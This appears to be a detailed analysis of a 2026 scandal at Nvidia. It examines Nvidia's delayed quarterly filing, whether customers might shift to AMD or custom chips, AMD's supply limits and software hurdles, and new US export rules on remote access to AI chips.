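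Inventory would be a more direct sign of lost customers, but it is ambiguous because unsold chips pile up both when customers cancel orders and when a company is preparing to launch a new product.

The order backlog, the value of orders that Nvidia has accepted but not yet delivered, has a similar problem. It changes from one quarter to the next as follows:

Backlog at the end = backlog at the start + new orders − deliveries − cancellations

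Suppose, using invented figures, that Nvidia starts a quarter with a backlog of $500 billion, receives $150 billion of new orders and delivers $120 billion. If customers also cancel $20 billion, the backlog still rises to $510 billion. A company could therefore truthfully announce a record backlog in a quarter when some customers cancelled orders. Investors would need a separate figure for cancellations to see whether that had happened.

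### The late quarterly report

Nvidia usually files its detailed quarterly report, the 10-Q, on the day it announces its results. This time it told investors to expect the report in "the coming weeks", according to Oreskovic.

Companies update their risk disclosures in the 10-Q, so new wording about the inquiry, export rules or customer demand could show what Nvidia's lawyers thought had changed since the summer.

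On 1 December Kress told an investor conference that Nvidia was "well into completing" its quarterly report. Three days later the company missed the deadline, for the first time since 2006, and its shares fell 7.8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). As of 5 December, Nvidia had therefore not published an updated list of risks to compare with the previous one.

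In a notice explaining the delay, Nvidia disclosed a material weakness in its internal controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed. It said senior management had failed to set "an appropriate tone" and had not reported relationships as company policy required. As a result, accounting firm PwC's earlier audit of Nvidia's controls is no longer valid, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026).

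The $115.8 billion may still be correct. The weakness Nvidia described concerns the conduct of senior managers, and the company said it had found no resulting errors in its earlier accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

The notice also disclosed a review that could affect revenue more directly. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that Nvidia is re-examining certain shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan to check whether they complied with US rules and whether they affect its accounting. If some broke the rules, Nvidia might have to reconsider how it recorded the sales, or stop supplying the buyers.

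### What is known about customers

On the results call, Kress said that Nvidia had been in touch with its customers, suppliers and partners and that they were "all 100% behind us". Kerravala also reports that hyperscale companies had put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous platform, Grace Blackwell.

This kind of support is hard to measure, because a customer can fully support Nvidia in November and still give a tenth of its next order to another supplier.

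Nvidia named many of the largest buyers in its results release. It said that Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius were already running Vera Rubin systems, and that Meta planned to install more of them. It also said that OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business were building with its new Vera processors, and that Anthropic was getting more Nvidia capacity through cloud providers.

But these are Nvidia's descriptions of its customers, not the customers' own statements of support. They come from a list of highlights for a quarter that ended before the scandal, so they don't show whether a company that was installing Vera Rubin in October had reconsidered by November.

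Neither Oreskovic's report on the results nor ABC News' report of 4 December on the late filing names a customer that cancelled, delayed or moved an order because of the scandal. This is some evidence that Nvidia did not lose a major buyer like Microsoft or Meta, since such a loss would have been a major part of either story. It is much weaker evidence against smaller changes, because buyers rarely announce order cuts, and a company that still needs scarce Nvidia chips has a good reason to keep quiet.

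### Why buyers might stay

The allegations are about where some of Nvidia's chips went, so an American cloud company that disapproves of what it has read can still expect the same performance from the chips it ordered. Switching to another supplier would have several drawbacks.

One is the wait for a replacement. Suppose a buyer can have Nvidia's chips in January or a competitor's in September, and that either would earn good money until newer chips undercut both, five years after that January. Waiting eight months would use up about 13% of that time. The competitor's chips would have to be considerably cheaper or better to make up for the delay, and the buyer might have a finished data centre sitting empty in the meantime.

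Customers who switch from Nvidia may also have to adapt their software. Programmers have used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to run software on its chips since 2007. Many AI developers use CUDA only indirectly, through general tools such as PyTorch that also support other chips, so moving a simple program can be easy.

The code that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's hardware is the difficult part to move. They have to rewrite it for the new chip, check that the results still match and work out why some of it runs slower. This may be worth doing for a company that runs a few large models on tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers has a harder problem, because its customers own the software and may not want to change it.

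Kerravala argues that Nvidia's real advantage is the systems, software and supply chain around its chips. Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, is a complete rack in which 72 accelerators work together, with Nvidia's own processors and networking. Once a buyer has designed a building's power and cooling for these racks, it can't easily put another company's equipment in the same space.

Contracts may also keep customers from leaving quickly. A cloud company that cancels may owe Nvidia money, and it has often already promised the computing power to its own customers. An AI lab that needs thousands of accelerators in March will probably care more about a late delivery than about a scandal at its supplier.

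All these reasons are strongest for chips a customer has already ordered and weaker for its next data centre, because the customer has not yet designed the building or signed the contracts.

A customer can also become less dependent on Nvidia without buying less from it. Suppose Nvidia starts a year with 80% of the AI chip market. If total spending on AI chips rises by 90% that year and Nvidia's sales rise by 75%, its share falls to about 74%. Nvidia would have met its growth forecast exactly, even though its competitors gained a good deal of business.

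### When lost orders would become visible

Nvidia's main products for the next two years are Vera Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, and Feynman, due in 2028. A customer that lost trust in Nvidia in November 2026 would probably still take the Vera Rubin systems it had ordered and look for alternatives to the later products.

The queue of unfilled orders could delay the effect on revenue further. If customers had already ordered six months' worth of chips and new orders then fell to 75% of deliveries, Nvidia could keep delivering at the same rate for two years before the queue ran out.

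In practice the problem would become apparent sooner, because orders have delivery dates and Nvidia is counting on rapid growth. Its managers would see new orders fall long before outsiders saw the drop in the revenue figures.

The results for the quarter ending 31 January 2027 will be the first to cover a period after the scandal broke. Revenue below $126.1 billion would be a bad sign, although a parts shortage could also cause it. Nvidia's next update on fiscal 2028 should be more informative, especially when compared with its competitors' forecasts. If Nvidia expected less growth while AMD and the custom-chip companies expected more, customers would probably be moving away from Nvidia. If they all expected less growth, weaker AI spending would be the more likely cause.

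## Whether AMD could take Nvidia's customers

AMD's data-centre business is so much smaller than Nvidia's that if 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue moved to AMD, AMD's would rise by almost 13%. AMD already had suitable products and several very large customers before the scandal. Its main problem was a shortage of chips to sell, and a new buyer who decided to switch in November would probably have waited until at least the spring of 2027 for a first delivery.

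### AMD's results and its forecast for 2027

AMD's revenue was $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Blackwood, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, 2026). The quarter ended on 26 September (ServerNews, *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое*, 2026), more than a month before the New York Times first reported on Alice Huang.

Data centres brought in $8.55 billion of that, up 97% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). AMD gave no separate figure for accelerators. The data centre total also includes EPYC processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary servers and work alongside accelerators in AI systems.

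Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 12.6 times AMD's. Its lead in accelerators alone is probably greater, because general-purpose processors make up a larger share of AMD's data-centre revenue than of Nvidia's. Nvidia's revenue grew by about $19 billion in one quarter, more than twice AMD's total data-centre revenue.

AMD was not catching up, either. Its data-centre revenue grew by 97% over a year in which Nvidia's total revenue grew by 103%.

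AMD expected that to change. On 3 November, before Nvidia's board opened its inquiry, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, forecast that the company's revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that about 80% of that revenue would come from data centres (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*). Data centres supplied 64% of AMD's revenue in the third quarter. If their share is similar for all of 2026, AMD's data-centre revenue would grow by roughly 125% in 2027. Nvidia forecasts total revenue growth of about 75% for nearly the same period.

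AMD was already planning to gain on Nvidia in 2027, so a gain that year will be evidence of a scandal effect only if it is larger than AMD had planned.

### What a 1% shift would mean for each company

One per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue is $1.08 billion, which equals 12.6% of AMD's $8.55 billion. The table applies the same calculation to larger shifts.

| Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that moves to AMD | Amount per quarter | Rise in AMD's data-centre revenue |
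|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.1 billion | 13% |
| 5% | $5.4 billion | 63% |
| 10% | $10.8 billion | 126% |

This assumes buyers pay AMD as much as they would have paid Nvidia. If AMD charged 20% less for the same work, a 1% shift would raise its data-centre revenue by about 10%.

A shift of this size would be much easier to see in AMD's accounts than in Nvidia's. A loss of $1.1 billion could go unnoticed within the $3.9 billion margin of error on Nvidia's forecast. AMD forecast $17 billion for its fourth quarter, give or take 3%, or about $0.5 billion.

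The same arithmetic makes the rise in AMD's shares look less excessive. AMD's market value grew by $108.5 billion over 9 and 10 November, according to MarketWatch's *AMD's stock fades* (2026). An extra $1.1 billion a quarter, about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, would add 8% to AMD's total revenue. A proportional rise in its market value would be about $59 billion. The two-day rise therefore corresponds to a lasting shift to AMD of a little under 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less after allowing for AMD's rebound from the election sell-off. This is a crude way to value a company, but it shows that investors could justify the rise without believing that Microsoft or Meta would abandon Nvidia.

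### AMD's products and its largest contracts

AMD's newest accelerator is the MI455X, part of its MI450 series. AMD sells it in Helios, a complete rack that competes with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. According to *AMD, 앤트로픽과 2GW AI 인프라 구축⋯美 슈퍼컴퓨터 시장도 확대* (황, 2026), Helios combines the MI455X with AMD's Venice processors, Pensando networking and ROCm software.

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. Su told analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo and other server makers would start shipping their own versions. AMD says the next series, the MI500, should follow in 2027.

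Companies usually announce the largest AI chip deals in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power that the equipment can draw. These are some of AMD's:

| Customer | Announced | Size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | up to 6 GW | second half of 2026 for the first gigawatt |
| Anthropic | 22 July 2026 | up to 2 GW | first half of 2027 for the first gigawatt |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | by 2 September 2026 | up to 0.25 GW on top of existing systems | 2027 |

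Particle.news' *AMD Tops Q3, Raises Q4 Outlook on Data-Center Strength* and Constellation Research give the details of the OpenAI deal. James (2026) covers the Anthropic deal in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) covers the HUMAIN deal. In July, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) also described joint design work with Meta for gigawatt-scale deployments.

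All of this came before 29 October, so the scandal cannot have caused any of it. But it shows that some of the world's largest buyers were willing to use AMD's accelerators while Jensen Huang was still firmly in charge of Nvidia.

AMD offered some of Nvidia's customers financial incentives as well as chips. The OpenAI deal included an option to buy about 160 million AMD shares. At the closing price on 13 November, those shares were worth about $85 billion, before subtracting whatever OpenAI has to pay for them. AMD also plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

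These incentives make AMD's sales look better than they are. A main topic of AMD's November results call was how customers' rights to buy AMD shares affect its accounts, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount and deduct their value from revenue. If the scandal made buyers want a second supplier more, AMD might benefit by offering smaller incentives, even if it sold no more chips.

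### Whether AMD could make enough chips

Su said on 17 November that demand for AI chips still far exceeded supply, according to Newtalk's *蘇姿丰發聲挺黃仁勳* (2026). The shortage supports AMD's prices, but it means that a customer leaving Nvidia would also have to wait for AMD's chips.

AMD's existing customers had already claimed much of its output for 2027 and planned to install about 3 GW of its systems that year. When an analyst asked whether they would have the money and land to do it, Su said AMD had planned the expansion with them and that "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the individual data centre. Her answer was meant to reassure investors that the demand was real, but it also meant that those chips were not available to new customers.

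AMD's suppliers would need to deliver about 6% more data-centre products than planned in 2027 for it to win 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and almost 60% more for it to win 10%. These are rough estimates. If AMD's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, its total for the year would be about $52 billion. Growth of 80% would bring 2027 revenue to $93 billion, about $75 billion of it from data centres. At the latest quarterly rate, 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue is $4.3 billion a year.

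An extra 6% seems possible, since Su said AMD was working with its suppliers to increase output. But an extra 60% in 2027 does not seem possible, because AMD would need more wafers, packaging, memory and substrates all at once. Any TSMC capacity that Nvidia gave up would meet only part of that need. A Helios rack also needs AMD's Venice processors, and Su said early demand for those was the strongest AMD had seen for any EPYC generation.

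Memory supply looks especially tight. AMD said higher memory and component costs were already hurting PC sales, and it was planning for a double-digit percentage fall in the number of PCs sold in 2027. Lower PC sales might free some of AMD's wafers at TSMC for server chips made with the same process, but would not provide the stacked memory or advanced packaging that accelerators need.

AMD's investments in substrates, packaging and testing, which Wang reported in October, support this cautious view. These investments and Nvidia's let Taiwanese suppliers plan as far ahead as 2029 and 2030.

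The investment makes AMD a more credible long-term supplier than waiting for Nvidia to release capacity would. But AMD is planning for 2030, and the investment won't increase the supply of substrates in early 2027. AMD was also acting on a forecast unrelated to the scandal. Wang traces AMD's plans to an announcement Su made in Taiwan in May.

AMD's existing customers could probably move more business to it faster than new customers could. The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts are for "up to" 6 GW and 2 GW respectively, so either company might take more of that capacity, or take it sooner, without signing a new contract. Such a shift away from Nvidia would not be reported as a new order.

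### Moving software from CUDA to ROCm

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, and the hard part of switching to it is moving the code that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips. Even small differences in rounding matter, because they can build up over a long training run. Engineers also have to test the software that passes data between thousands of accelerators, where one slow connection can hold up all the others.

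Most of the cost of moving software to AMD's chips is fixed, so it matters far less to a large buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that the move costs $50 million. That would add 1% to the bill of an AI lab that spends $5 billion on accelerators, which a small discount from AMD would cover, but it would double the bill of a company that spends $50 million.

This fits AMD's list of customers, which includes several of the world's largest buyers. Anthropic was already using an earlier AMD accelerator, the MI355X, when it signed its contract in July, so it had done some of the work. Su said that customers were running their latest models on Helios with very strong performance, but she was describing her own company's product a few weeks after the first racks arrived.

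Switching to AMD is also getting easier. OpenAI and AMD are adapting OpenAI's models to the MI455X with Triton, a programming language for routines that engineers would otherwise write in CUDA. A programmer can write a routine once in Triton and compile it for either company's chips, although the best speed may still require separate tuning. Anthropic and AMD are using Anthropic's model, Claude, to adapt programs to AMD's accelerators and speed up the development of ROCm. If AI can do most of this work, CUDA will be much less of an obstacle to leaving Nvidia than it used to be, including for smaller customers.

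*黄仁勋个人风波引发英伟达股价大跌，AMD三季报后收涨13.26%* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), was more sceptical. It argued that AMD still had to prove that its platform was mature and that customers could move to it easily, and that becoming a secure second supplier was a more realistic goal than displacing Nvidia. Even as a second supplier, AMD could grow enormously by winning a few per cent of Nvidia's business.

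### How long a new customer would wait

OpenAI, which has one of AMD's two largest contracts in the table, signed in 2025 and expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter of 2026, a delay of about a year. Su said in November 2025 that the companies were planning several quarters ahead to make sure the power and supply chain would be ready.

Anthropic's wait is five to eleven months, from the announcement on 22 July to the first half of 2027. It was already an AMD customer, which probably helped.

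If a buyer had signed a contract on 9 November, the day after Nvidia's board opened its inquiry, it would receive its first systems between April and October 2027, assuming the same wait of five to eleven months. A company new to AMD might have to wait until the end of 2027. Few companies would commit billions of dollars the day after a scandal broke, so deliveries would realistically start later than these dates.

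A large buyer would also want to test AMD's equipment before relying on it. It might run its own models on a few racks, measure how often parts fail over several weeks, and order in volume only if the results were good. Even Meta, one of AMD's lead customers, was still testing early Helios systems in early November, according to a Reuters report cited by 박. By the time a new customer finished testing, the MI500 might be close enough to release to be worth waiting for.

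Smaller companies can switch faster by renting AMD's accelerators from a cloud provider such as Oracle. But the provider has usually paid for those chips already, so AMD's revenue would rise only when the provider ordered more.

### Custom chips and Google's TPUs

Customers that leave Nvidia need not switch to AMD. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from hyperscale companies, and the biggest of them have their own chips. To rely less on Nvidia, Google could order more of its TPUs and Amazon more of its Trainium chips, which their engineers already know how to use.

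That would help specialists such as Broadcom and MediaTek but do nothing for AMD's accelerator sales.

For a company without a custom chip, developing one would take much longer than buying from AMD. Designing a chip and getting it into production usually takes years, and the company has to buy enough of them to justify the design cost. A project started because of the scandal would probably produce nothing in volume before late 2028, so the custom chips likely to benefit over the next two years are existing designs.

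Google's TPUs are the most direct threat to AMD because outside customers can rent them through Google's cloud business. A buyer who moves to TPUs also has to adapt its CUDA software, but Google manages the chips, racks and building. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes both companies as challengers to Nvidia.

AMD's better opportunity may be among Nvidia's other data-centre customers, such as neoclouds and industrial companies. Most of them are too small to design their own chips, and some would not want to depend on Google, which competes with them. But these customers would also find it hardest to justify moving their software, and several neoclouds depend on Nvidia for financing.

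AMD can earn revenue even when a customer chooses a custom chip. OpenAI picked AMD's EPYC processors to run alongside the accelerators in its first custom systems. OpenAI is therefore using chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own, and large buyers will probably do something similar rather than switch entirely from one supplier to another. AMD has also agreed to buy Taalas, which develops specialised chips for running finished AI models quickly.

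### What AMD and outside observers said after 8 November

Su first spoke publicly about Jensen Huang's departure at a conference in Austin in mid-November. She praised Nvidia and called Huang, a relative of hers, an outstanding leader. She avoided a direct answer when asked whether AMD would benefit from the change at Nvidia, according to *리사 수 AMD CEO, '오촌당숙' 젠슨 황 스캔들에 "소음 가라앉을 것* (권, 2026).

In IT之家's *这是AMD的巨大机遇* (2026), Su discusses AMD's general position and the demand for AI infrastructure. The headline, which translates as "This is a huge opportunity for AMD", makes her sound much less restrained and reads like a comment on Huang's exit. Neither account of her remarks mentions a new customer, enquiry or order.

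Her silence is only weak evidence that there were none, since AMD had little reason to advertise for customers it could not yet supply.

Outside observers mostly described what buyers might do. In *בשוק כבר מסמנים את שתי המניות שירוויחו בגדול מהמפלה של הואנג*, the Israeli business newspaper Globes (2026) reported that analysts warned the uncertainty could push cloud companies to diversify their suppliers sooner. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told MarketWatch that AMD was "the first stop" for investors who wanted to rely less on Nvidia. Afsheen Afshar of Pilot Wave Holdings said that share prices can react quickly to trouble at Nvidia, but a lasting gain for AMD "requires customers to make long-term architecture and procurement decisions".

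The Information wrote that Huang's departure was likely to strengthen a shift in sentiment towards AMD and other smaller rivals. It also reported that these rivals had started winning over customers before he resigned, including Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres. Huang returned a week later, which removed part of the reason to expect the shift to speed up.

Buyers who wanted to avoid controversy over exports to China may also have hesitated to choose AMD. In mid-November the research firm Hunterbrook alleged that AMD had "its own China problem", with export violations similar to those alleged at Nvidia. Hunterbrook had bet against AMD's shares, which fell 15% in half an hour before recovering, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Stock Dives 15% Over Shortseller Report Alleging Export Control Violations*.

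A large order for AMD chips announced soon after the scandal would be weak evidence that the scandal had helped AMD, because AMD and the buyer would probably have been negotiating since the summer. The evidence would be stronger if AMD raised its 2027 growth forecast well above the 80% it gave on 3 November and attributed the increase to new customers rather than faster deliveries to OpenAI and Anthropic.

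## Export controls after the scandal and their effect on both companies

Tighter export controls could reduce Nvidia's sales even if its customers remained satisfied. The controls also cover AMD's advanced chips, so AMD wouldn't gain the sales that became illegal for Nvidia.

The US government tightened export controls in November 2026, and by early December Congress was close to tightening them again. Officials had been drafting the November rule since at least August, so the scandal can explain at most its timing and some of its contents. The sales at risk and the likely fines look small compared with Nvidia's revenue, unless the government took the extreme step of stopping Nvidia from exporting.

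### What Jensen Huang told Congress

House members questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Huang had reportedly told Congress in March 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion (Deutscher, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, 2026).

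Huang accepted that smuggling happens, but not that Alice Huang's former company, Megaspeed, took part. His prepared remarks said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Meeks is a political opponent of the administration and was describing a private interview, but his account fits what Huang told the Senate in public two days later.

Nvidia may find it harder to explain a New York Times report, cited by Deutscher, that it sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after putting the company on an internal "block list". That is close to the $787 million of later imports that Bloomberg found, so the two reports may describe the same chips. The chips could have reached Megaspeed through server makers, but if Nvidia sold them directly, it ignored its own list.

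### The servers found in China

The New York Times also reported that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips had reached companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Straits Times ran the article as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026).

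The reporters used filings with China's central bank that list servers pledged as loan collateral. The filings include serial numbers but do not mention Nvidia. The reporters looked up the numbers on the websites of two server makers, Super Micro and Gigabyte, to find out which processors the servers contained.

These filings are stronger evidence than anonymous accounts of how many chips crossed the border. The serial numbers match real products, and a borrower that pledged servers it didn't have would be deceiving its lender. However, Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI lab, disputes other financing filings that seem to show it renting banned Nvidia servers in China, according to Grunewald.

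The United States bars exports of H100 and Blackwell chips to China. It has allowed some H200 sales there since December 2025, but many of the filings are older.

The filings do not show who sold the servers to the Chinese companies. Super Micro said it did not do business with them, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter. The reporters could not reach Alice Huang.

If each server held the usual eight chips, 400 servers would contain about 3,200, just over 1% of the 240,000 chips that The Information reported. At the price in Megaspeed's order from Aivres, the servers would have cost about $100 million, although Blackwell servers are more expensive. Reuters separately examined firms linked to Alice Huang and counted $270 million of AI servers. Each figure supports the claim that restricted chips reached these companies, but both are far too small to confirm the $7.5 billion total.

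### Nvidia's reply and its tracking plan

Nvidia did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. In his opening statement to the House committees, Huang said the company had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

Nvidia had announced stricter checks the day before, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. It will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location and identity. It will also hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang, and keep inspecting customers' sites, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

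Tracking should make diversion harder to hide. If a chip stopped sending its location from Malaysia, or started sending it from Shanghai, Nvidia would have a reason to investigate and stop further sales. But the plan covers only "some" data centres, and smugglers might find a way to disable the tool or fake a location. Tracking also does nothing about remote access, because a rented chip stays where Nvidia expects it to be.

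Better tracking would also weaken Nvidia's main defence, which Gioino describes as a claim that the company did not know about the diversion. Nvidia would find it much harder to claim this once it had location data for its chips.

### The state of the inquiries

The Commerce and Justice departments are criminally investigating Megaspeed. Singapore is investigating whether the company made false declarations about server purchases, and whether servers it sent to Malaysia went on to another country. American and Singaporean officials questioned Alice Huang in 2025, and Singapore let her go because it lacked the evidence to charge her, the Associated Press reports.

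The Justice Department took over the American case after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials to ask about her detention, according to reports cited by Grunewald. The order of events doesn't show that the inquiry caused the transfer, but Congress is likely to ask about it.

Nvidia's board, the SEC and Congress are conducting separate inquiries. The company is also checking whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with the rules.

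Republicans will lose control of the House in January, but Nvidia may not face much harsher questioning than it does now. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness". According to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026), the top Republicans on two House committees suggested that his answers had not satisfied them. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker, has indicated that Huang will face another hearing in the new Congress.

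President Trump has said the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. Meeks questions that assurance, saying that Trump claimed a thorough investigation had cleared Huang, but that Huang testified that nobody from the administration had ever contacted him or Nvidia's staff. That testimony can't cover every contact about Megaspeed, because Nvidia audited Megaspeed in 2025 at the government's request. An investigation that had not interviewed Huang or his staff would be a weak basis for clearing him, although investigators can learn a lot without speaking to their subject. Trump's statement also does not settle whether Nvidia broke the rules.

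### The rule in force since 19 November

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes two main changes for chip companies.

The first concerns how a data centre uses its chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule treats Macau the same way and applies worldwide.

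The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, if they were all H100s, would be about 180 times the threshold.

A Japanese data centre that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company is below the threshold. If it shares workloads with a second site that rents another 400 to Chinese customers, the rule can treat the two sites as one, which puts them over the threshold. Their next shipment of chips to rent to Chinese customers would then need a licence. The rule can also cover a data centre that buys its chips for Japanese customers and later switches to Chinese customers.

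The second change requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports them. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but it still needs one if it rents enough computing power to Chinese companies.

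Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", which affect their ability to buy more chips. Nvidia and AMD could therefore lose sales to them even if the existing equipment keeps running.

### Whether Washington planned the rule before the scandal

The planning began well before October. Since November 2023, BIS had required licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and it reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The requirement did not cover remote access, the gap that Megaspeed used.

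By August, officials were working to close the gap, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said industry might see a draft as soon as September. The House had also passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

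The scandal may still have affected when the rule came out. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published in November, four days after Huang resigned, reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics, who were especially vocal at the time. An unpublished draft can also sit in a department for months, and the scandal made further delay embarrassing.

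The scandal could also have made the rule stricter. Morrison Foerster says lawyers had generally expected some of the changes but not others. However, few people outside the government knew what was in the draft, so the unexpected parts may already have been there before 29 October.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned Nvidia's culture of compliance. But days after the rule appeared, he said the United States did not need further limits on older Nvidia chips for China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The administration seems to have wanted to stop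 Chinese companies from renting the best chips while still letting them buy older ones.

### The defence bill

Congress may give the administration less choice over chip exports. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add them on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress still has to pass the defence bill.

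The most important of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar Nvidia, AMD and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would change little at first, because the government does not allow those sales now, but Nvidia would lose the chance of Trump approving them, as he did with the H200. If the bill became law around the end of 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, by which time Nvidia expects to be launching its second generation of chips after Blackwell.

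The plans for tighter export controls predate the scandal. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-focused measures to the defence bill. By September, Nvidia and AMD were both lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

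The scandal probably made that lobbying less effective. Analysts expected Huang's troubles and the Democrats' election gains to revive efforts to tighten curbs, according to The Star's *How Nvidia CEO’s troubles, US midterms may tighten China chip curbs* (2026). Tighter curbs would also hurt AMD, so its executives may have been less pleased by the scandal at its competitor than its shareholders were.

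### Which company is more exposed

Nvidia has much more to lose than AMD in dollars, but the two look similarly exposed as a share of revenue, judging by the last time the US government suddenly stopped their sales to China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20 and the MI308, weaker accelerators that Nvidia and AMD had designed for the Chinese market. Both companies wrote off stock and supply commitments as a result and reported the cost.

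| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Chip affected | H20 | MI308 |
| Cost of unsold stock and supply commitments | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Revenue in the quarter that included the cost | $44.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 10% |

In their annual reports, AMD attributed 24% of its 2024 revenue to China, including Hong Kong, and Nvidia attributed 13% of its revenue for the year to January 2025. These overall sales figures are less useful because AMD also sells PC and games-console chips that the AI rules don't cover, so its higher percentage does not mean its accelerator business depends more on China.

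South-East Asia is even harder to judge from the accounts. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to Singapore because it billed customers there, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that Megaspeed's chips had not entered Singapore at all. The revenue figure doesn't show where chips ended up. An investor who treated all the Singapore revenue as sales to suspicious buyers would greatly overstate the risk, since ordinary multinational companies also use the city for invoicing.

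Nvidia's forecasts of 17 November are better evidence of its current exposure, because it issued them the day after the rule became public and still raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028. Its managers evidently either expected the rule to cost the company little or expected other buyers to take the chips. AMD gave its 2027 forecast on 3 November, before the rule came out, so that forecast doesn't show how AMD expects the rule to affect its business.

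AMD also has some exposure outside East Asia. The rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries including Saudi Arabia, where HUMAIN plans to install up to 0.25 GW of additional AMD systems from 2027. That is about 8% of the 3 GW that AMD's customers plan to install that year. The US government may well grant the licences, but a delay would hurt AMD more than a similar delay would hurt Nvidia.

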